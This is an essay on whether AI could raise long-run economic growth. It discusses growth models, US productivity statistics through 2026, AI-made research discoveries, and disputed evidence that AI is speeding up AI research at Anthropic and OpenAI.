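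AI research could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress on that step adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without much effect on the economy, much as calculation became trillions of times cheaper without a lasting rise in growth.

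In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a far more dramatic result by assuming that AI fully automates software research. Their simple simulation reaches infinite output within six years, even with only 5% automation in other sectors. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. The result is consistent with the 9% estimate, which describes AI that still works alongside human researchers.

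Models that only count AI researchers may overstate the benefit of copying them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in a standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. More copies help only with tasks AI can already do. The remaining tasks require better systems, so the whole argument depends on how quickly those arrive.

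### Large models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class large models with writing and print, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense huge amounts of information into prices and categories. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. They reject the idea that large models are thinking agents, arguing that people can revise their beliefs about the world and choose new goals, while a large model reorganises what people have already written.

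This need not mean that AI's effects will be small. Farrell and colleagues see print and markets as central to the social changes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and think that comparing AI with them makes its potential effects look larger. In the Knight Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution" and say the real singularity began two centuries ago.

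The part of their view that matters for growth is that people still supply the new ideas. A better library helps human researchers find more, so it raises δ, the productivity of research, which has a level effect if ideas get harder to find. A machine that makes discoveries on its own adds to research effort, and a growing economy can buy more such machines. Large models can do both. They summarise existing work, and AI systems now prove previously unproved theorems, which is hard to describe as passing on what people already knew. But new theorems don't show that AI can take over research that depends on laboratories, field trials or patients.

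Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continuity on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Electric motors and computers support their view, since each took decades to change how firms worked. Even extremely capable AI could be adopted slowly, because firms may need to redesign jobs and customers may not trust the results, and slow adoption can keep growth low. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* names their paper and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, as the two papers that have attracted much of the recent debate about AI.

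Hanson's picture of copied workers suggests that adoption could be faster this time. A firm may need little reorganisation to use an AI that can work with the same software and follow the same instructions as an office worker, and training another one costs no more than a software update. A large potential gain also gives people a strong reason not to delay. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got both out of the country from the 1780s, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s, but half a century is a long time to wait for a change in growth.

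### Computers did cognitive work too

Some technologies before AI also did cognitive work rather than only moving information. Electronic computers took over arithmetic from rooms full of people employed as "computers". They also took over filing from clerks, and automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators who had connected calls by hand. Firms could copy the software at almost no cost, but growth did not speed up permanently.

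Hanson raises a version of this objection in the 2008 essay and answers it by comparing jobs to a landscape. Tasks that people do best are on high ground, and tasks that machines do best are under water. The water rises as machines improve. So far it has risen up a slope, and each improvement has displaced relatively few workers and often made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of car designers. But if human abilities form a wide plateau, the next small rise could flood a huge number of tasks at once.

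Information technology's share of private business income never exceeded about 4.3%, which supports the idea that computers took over only a small part of human work. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds now do most of the tasks in American private business, and growth stayed close to 2% while machines took over those tasks. Automating most tasks over 70 years is therefore not enough to change the growth rate. To change it, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks much faster, or take over almost all of them.

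### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti simulated both possibilities. In their model, the economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas make machines more productive, and machines improve faster than people do. Firms then automate more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more ideas. The tasks that people still do are weak links that hold back the whole economy.

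One simulation continues the past pattern of automation in American private business. The other assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
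| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | Growth approaches 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |

Both outcomes assume that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If past patterns continued, nobody could tell these futures apart for about 75 years. Even in 2060, income would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

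The slow simulation looks reassuringly ordinary until one asks why growth should eventually approach 19%. The answer depends on how much a 1% rise in total output eventually raises output per person, through more research and automation. Jones and Tonetti call this number Φ (phi), and growth explodes if it is above 1. Below 1, long-run growth is

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

With population growing by 1% a year and Φ at 0.95, this gives 19%. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%. The economy is so close to the threshold that small errors matter enormously. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links Φ to the speed of automation:

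Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%.

By this formula, Φ reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. The slow simulation uses 1.7%, a figure based on ChatGPT's answers about past automation. If the true rate were half as high, long-run growth would be only about 1.3%. The simulation is more useful for showing how slowly growth can accelerate than for predicting its long-run rate.

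The fast simulation has problems too. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American trend. Its results have also changed between versions. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed growth reaching 13% by 2040, instead of nearly 10%.

Critics think the slow simulation underestimates how fast automation will happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which discusses an earlier draft, objects that the model extrapolates from decades of data and gives little weight to AI's progress in the past few years. The model also treats all ideas as one stock, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from the rest of science. Firms in the model cannot direct research at bottlenecks, even though they would expect to make money by relieving expensive ones. The model also has no AI workers that firms can add quickly through investment.

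These are good objections to using the slow simulation as a forecast, and Hanson's plateau gives another reason to expect a break from past automation. But a model with faster feedback still needs a realistic speed for physical and supervised work. Jones points out that people are still working on self-driving cars more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for them. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be caring for confused dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for decades.

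### What each side has to show

The gain in output from AI could rise much faster than the share of tasks it takes over. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if cognitive work worth a third of GDP became free and unlimited, output would rise by only 18%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If the workers it replaced moved to other tasks and were as productive there, the gain would be about 78%. If workers moved in this way, making 90% of tasks free would multiply output by 27, and making 99% free would multiply it by about 720.

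People who expect a new growth mode therefore have to show that AI can take over nearly everything, including physical work, at a lower cost than human labour. Excelling at mathematics and programming is not enough, because those tasks are a small share of the economy. People who expect a new growth mode also have to show that the change will be quick, since a 27-fold gain means growth of about 18% a year if it takes 20 years, but only about 4% if it takes 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years, and expect much of the gain to arrive at the end, when automation removes the last bottlenecks.

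Assuming that AI can do tasks for free and without limit is also extreme. If AI could do at most nine times as much of each task as people do now, even full automation could raise output only about tenfold. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force. Rapid growth would therefore also require enough chips and electricity to run large numbers of AI workers.

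Even if a tenth of tasks are left to people, the 27-fold gain equals about 165 years of normal growth at 2%. People who expect continuity therefore need to show that humans will keep doing a much larger share of the work, or that automation will stay slow for a very long time. It would help to know which tasks will stay essential and whether firms can redesign work to need less of them, as shops and record companies did.

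The speed of automation would be a better early test than total output, because output looks similar for decades across Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. If machines began taking over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year across the whole economy, AI would have broken with the past even before growth changed much. If the rate stayed near 1.7% while AI kept improving on tests of reasoning, that would suggest the earlier pattern was continuing. The corresponding test for feedback within AI research is whether the gain per point on Epoch's index rises from 9% to 15%.

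## AI in research and in the productivity figures so far

Widespread use of AI began with ChatGPT in late 2022, so there are about four years of evidence. Computers took four decades to raise American productivity growth visibly, so it is too early to judge AI's effect. But economists have far better figures for these four years than for the early years of printing or the telegraph, and the figures already rule out some claims. AI has also fairly clearly made text, computer code and, in 2026, some kinds of mathematical proof cheaper to produce.

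### American productivity since 2019

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, faster than the average during the computer boom, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, though, it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

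| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The timing makes it harder to credit AI with the improvement. The figure for 2024 comes from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. Growth has been slower since then, even though AI has become much more capable. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. Combined with the average since 2019, this implies growth of about 1.8% a year in 2020–22, which was already faster than in the previous decade, before businesses could have gained much from AI.

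The figures are also too rough to show reliably whether AI has added a small amount, such as two or three tenths of a percentage point, to annual productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%. Less than three weeks later the estimate was 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* warns against treating one good quarter as a trend, and notes that trade had distorted the figures for the first half of that year.

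If AI caused all the productivity growth above the 2007–2019 rate, it added about 0.6 percentage points over the past year, compared with a speed-up of about one point in the late 1990s. But the faster growth has other possible causes. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose by 0.1%. Firms might have achieved this by giving work to AI, but they could also have used spare workers or bought other equipment. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may even be holding productivity back, presumably because fewer workers are moving to better jobs.

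Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation lowers labour's share by giving machines more tasks. The fall is therefore consistent with faster automation, but higher profit margins would also reduce labour's share.

Growth accounting could help separate these causes, as it did for computers. If, hypothetically, AI accounted for 0.5% of business income and firms' stock of it grew by 50% a year, it would add 0.5% × 50% = 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. That is about what computer hardware added in the early 1990s.

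### The productivity J-curve

AI's early gains might be missing from the statistics because firms are still reorganising, as they had to for electric motors and computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology may have to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and put its records in order. This work has lasting value, as a new warehouse does, but statisticians mostly leave it out of output, while they count the warehouse.

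Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and moves 2% of its workers to reorganisation for four years. Measured output falls to 98 and stays there, although everyone is working as hard as before. In the fifth year the workers return to their old jobs, the new methods make everyone 3% more productive, and measured output rises to 103. Measured growth is −2% in the first year, zero for the next three and 5.1% in the fifth. Because the statistics don't count the valuable work of reorganisation as output, measured growth is too low at first and too high in the fifth year, when 2 of the 5 extra units come from workers returning to jobs whose output is counted.

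The American figures show no such dip, and growth rose after 2022. Something else might have raised growth at the same time and hidden a dip, but that boost would have to be large to hide a transformation. Unmeasured spending makes measured growth too low only while that spending is rising as a share of output. If growth over the past year was really 4%, the share would have had to rise by about two percentage points. Four years at that pace would bring it to 8% of output, or roughly one working hour in twelve, which is hard to believe. A rise of a quarter of a point a year seems much more plausible, and would put true growth at about 2.35% instead of the measured 2.1%.

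The J-curve is also hard to test using national output, because it can explain slow productivity growth as firms still reorganising and fast growth as the reorganisation starting to raise productivity. Comparing individual firms would be a better test. If the J-curve is right, those that adopted AI most heavily should at first fall behind similar firms in measured productivity and later overtake them.

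### Discoveries in autumn 2026

A lasting rise in the growth rate would probably begin in research, where AI's achievements are far more striking than the productivity figures. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Each added variable doubles the time needed to try every combination. Better methods existed, but a widely used conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that, in the worst cases, the work required by any method grows by at least some fixed factor with each added variable.

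Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the conjecture. The algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables, and it can also count the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation, and a version in the proof checker Lean confirms the result.

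The algorithm may have little direct economic value, because the theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and existing programs may be faster on the problems businesses have. It matters more for growth that the model did the research itself rather than only helping human researchers.

In one physics case, an outsider chose the problem. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, wanted a challenge that was hard because of the amount of calculation, since nobody can say in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude met the challenge within a month by computing a nine-loop amplitude, a very precise prediction of how particles scatter, in a simplified theory that physicists study.

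In biology, AI has made other research tools faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, Claude sped up more than 30 models of proteins and other molecules by about fourfold on average. In earlier work, Claude had designed proteins to attach to target molecules, spending up to $10,000 on computing per target. If that whole cost fell fourfold, the maximum would be $2,500. The saving would be large, but it looks like a level effect unless Claude can keep finding similar savings.

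### Whether discovery as a whole has sped up

A few famous results don't show that discovery in general is faster, so Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, collected long series of discoveries and looked for a change around January 2026. The table gives some of their figures, which run to August at the latest, and adds a later result for matrix multiplication.

| | Earlier record | 2026 |
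|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in cURL, which transfers data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Combinatorics papers submitted to arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 points a year since 2013 | No visible change in pace |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3713 in 2024 | 2.25 in November |

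The discovery of security flaws has accelerated most clearly, and AI found at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. The number of flaws reported rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. Attackers may start using a flaw months or years after it is discovered, so the gap may close. It could also mean that many of the extra discoveries matter less.

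Paper counts have the same weakness. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself, and that papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. However, several of the most important results came after June.

Matrix multiplication shows how quickly such conclusions can go out of date. Its exponent measures how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger. In August Cunningham and Rush saw no acceleration, because six improvements since 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's AI then lowered it by about 0.12, some fifty times as much, and proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible value. This is an unusually clear example of a line of research with no improvements left to find, even with more AI mathematicians.

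Even a large acceleration in a few fields might not be noticeable in the economy. Suppose AI doubled the number of ideas found in fields that produce a tenth of all useful ideas and changed nothing elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, where ideas grow by 1.33% a year, growth would rise to about 1.47%. That increase is much smaller than the revision to a single quarter of American productivity, and it would appear only after firms had put the new ideas to use. Research published in autumn 2026 could not have affected the productivity figures that end in September.

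### Faster research on AI itself

AI could have a stronger effect on growth if it speeds up its own development. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to study this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

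The blogger nostalgebraist gives another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled, but in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year later. If so, the new training method would explain both companies' doublings without AI speeding up the research.

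A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on text from its own computer code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

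*gw's Shortform* (2026) objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and use much more computing power at once. The fall in loss would then be a level effect that ends once OpenAI has caught up. This seems at least as likely as an acceleration driven by AI, because less than a year is too little data to distinguish the two. Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do for research. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

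### Bottlenecks in research

Reports from inside Anthropic suggest that some parts of AI research have sped up much more than the whole. Anthropic reports that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in an argument described on METR's *Notes* page, infers from this that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. In the weak-link formula, the gain depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If coding made up a third of the value of research, eight times as much code would double research output with σ at 1, but raise it by only about 40% with σ at 0.5.

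O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, mentions informal reports from staff that AI has made researchers twelve times as productive. If overall progress has only doubled, either the staff are exaggerating or something else is holding research back. O'Shei suggests it is the experiments. Engineers can now write and debug a test in hours, but they still need computer time, electricity and clean data to run it.

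AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without human help. People take longer to understand a proof than Lean takes to check it. The page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". If people have to understand a result before they can build on it, this need will slow further progress, but AI systems that can use each other's proofs may not have to wait.

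Scientific papers without such proofs still need human readers. In October 2026 arXiv, the main website for sharing new papers in mathematics and physics, limited each person to two submissions a month and called this a stopgap response to AI. Readers' time was also scarce after the invention of printing, but AI differs from the press in that it can write the text as well.

Biology and medicine have slower bottlenecks. Anthropic's protein design competition includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs, because a computer's prediction is not enough to show that a protein works. A medicine then has to go through trials in people. Doctors have to wait five years to learn whether it improves five-year survival, however quickly AI designed it. AI could still help by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail.

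Health gains are another result of research that output per hour doesn't fully measure. Conversable Economist suggests that progress against cancer, heart disease and other illnesses might matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. More years of healthy life would be a huge benefit even if measured productivity hardly changed.

### What would distinguish a lasting change

AI is probably most comparable to computers in the late 1990s. Counting from the first commercial products, AI is where computers were in the mid-1950s, but it spreads through computers and networks that firms already own, so it need not take four more decades to reach the late-1990s stage. By 1999 economists had seen about four years of faster growth and could not tell whether it would last. They have about as many years of evidence now, but the speed-up is weaker and AI may not have caused it.

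If AI has only a level effect, it might add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth for a decade and leave output per hour about 6% above its old path. If the extra growth continued, the gap would reach about 13% after 20 years. AI's share of business income would give an earlier clue. Computers' share rose during their boom, then fell as their prices kept falling. If AI's share kept rising while AI got cheaper, firms would be finding new uses for it faster than its old uses lost value.

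In research, the most informative evidence would come from fields where checking an answer is slow and expensive. A steady increase in the number of effective new medicines or crop varieties, without a similar increase in spending, would show that AI had eased some of the bottlenecks. A single jump in the number could equally be a level effect.

Repeated accelerations, especially within a single AI company, would be better evidence than one that AI is speeding up its own development. Nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for one doubling in the rate of progress at each company. If Anthropic's rate doubled again without a new training method or much more computing power, it would be hard to explain any other way. Similarly, the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss should return towards 0.022 once OpenAI has used up its backlog if the company is catching up, but should stay near 0.156 or increase if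 AI is driving the acceleration.
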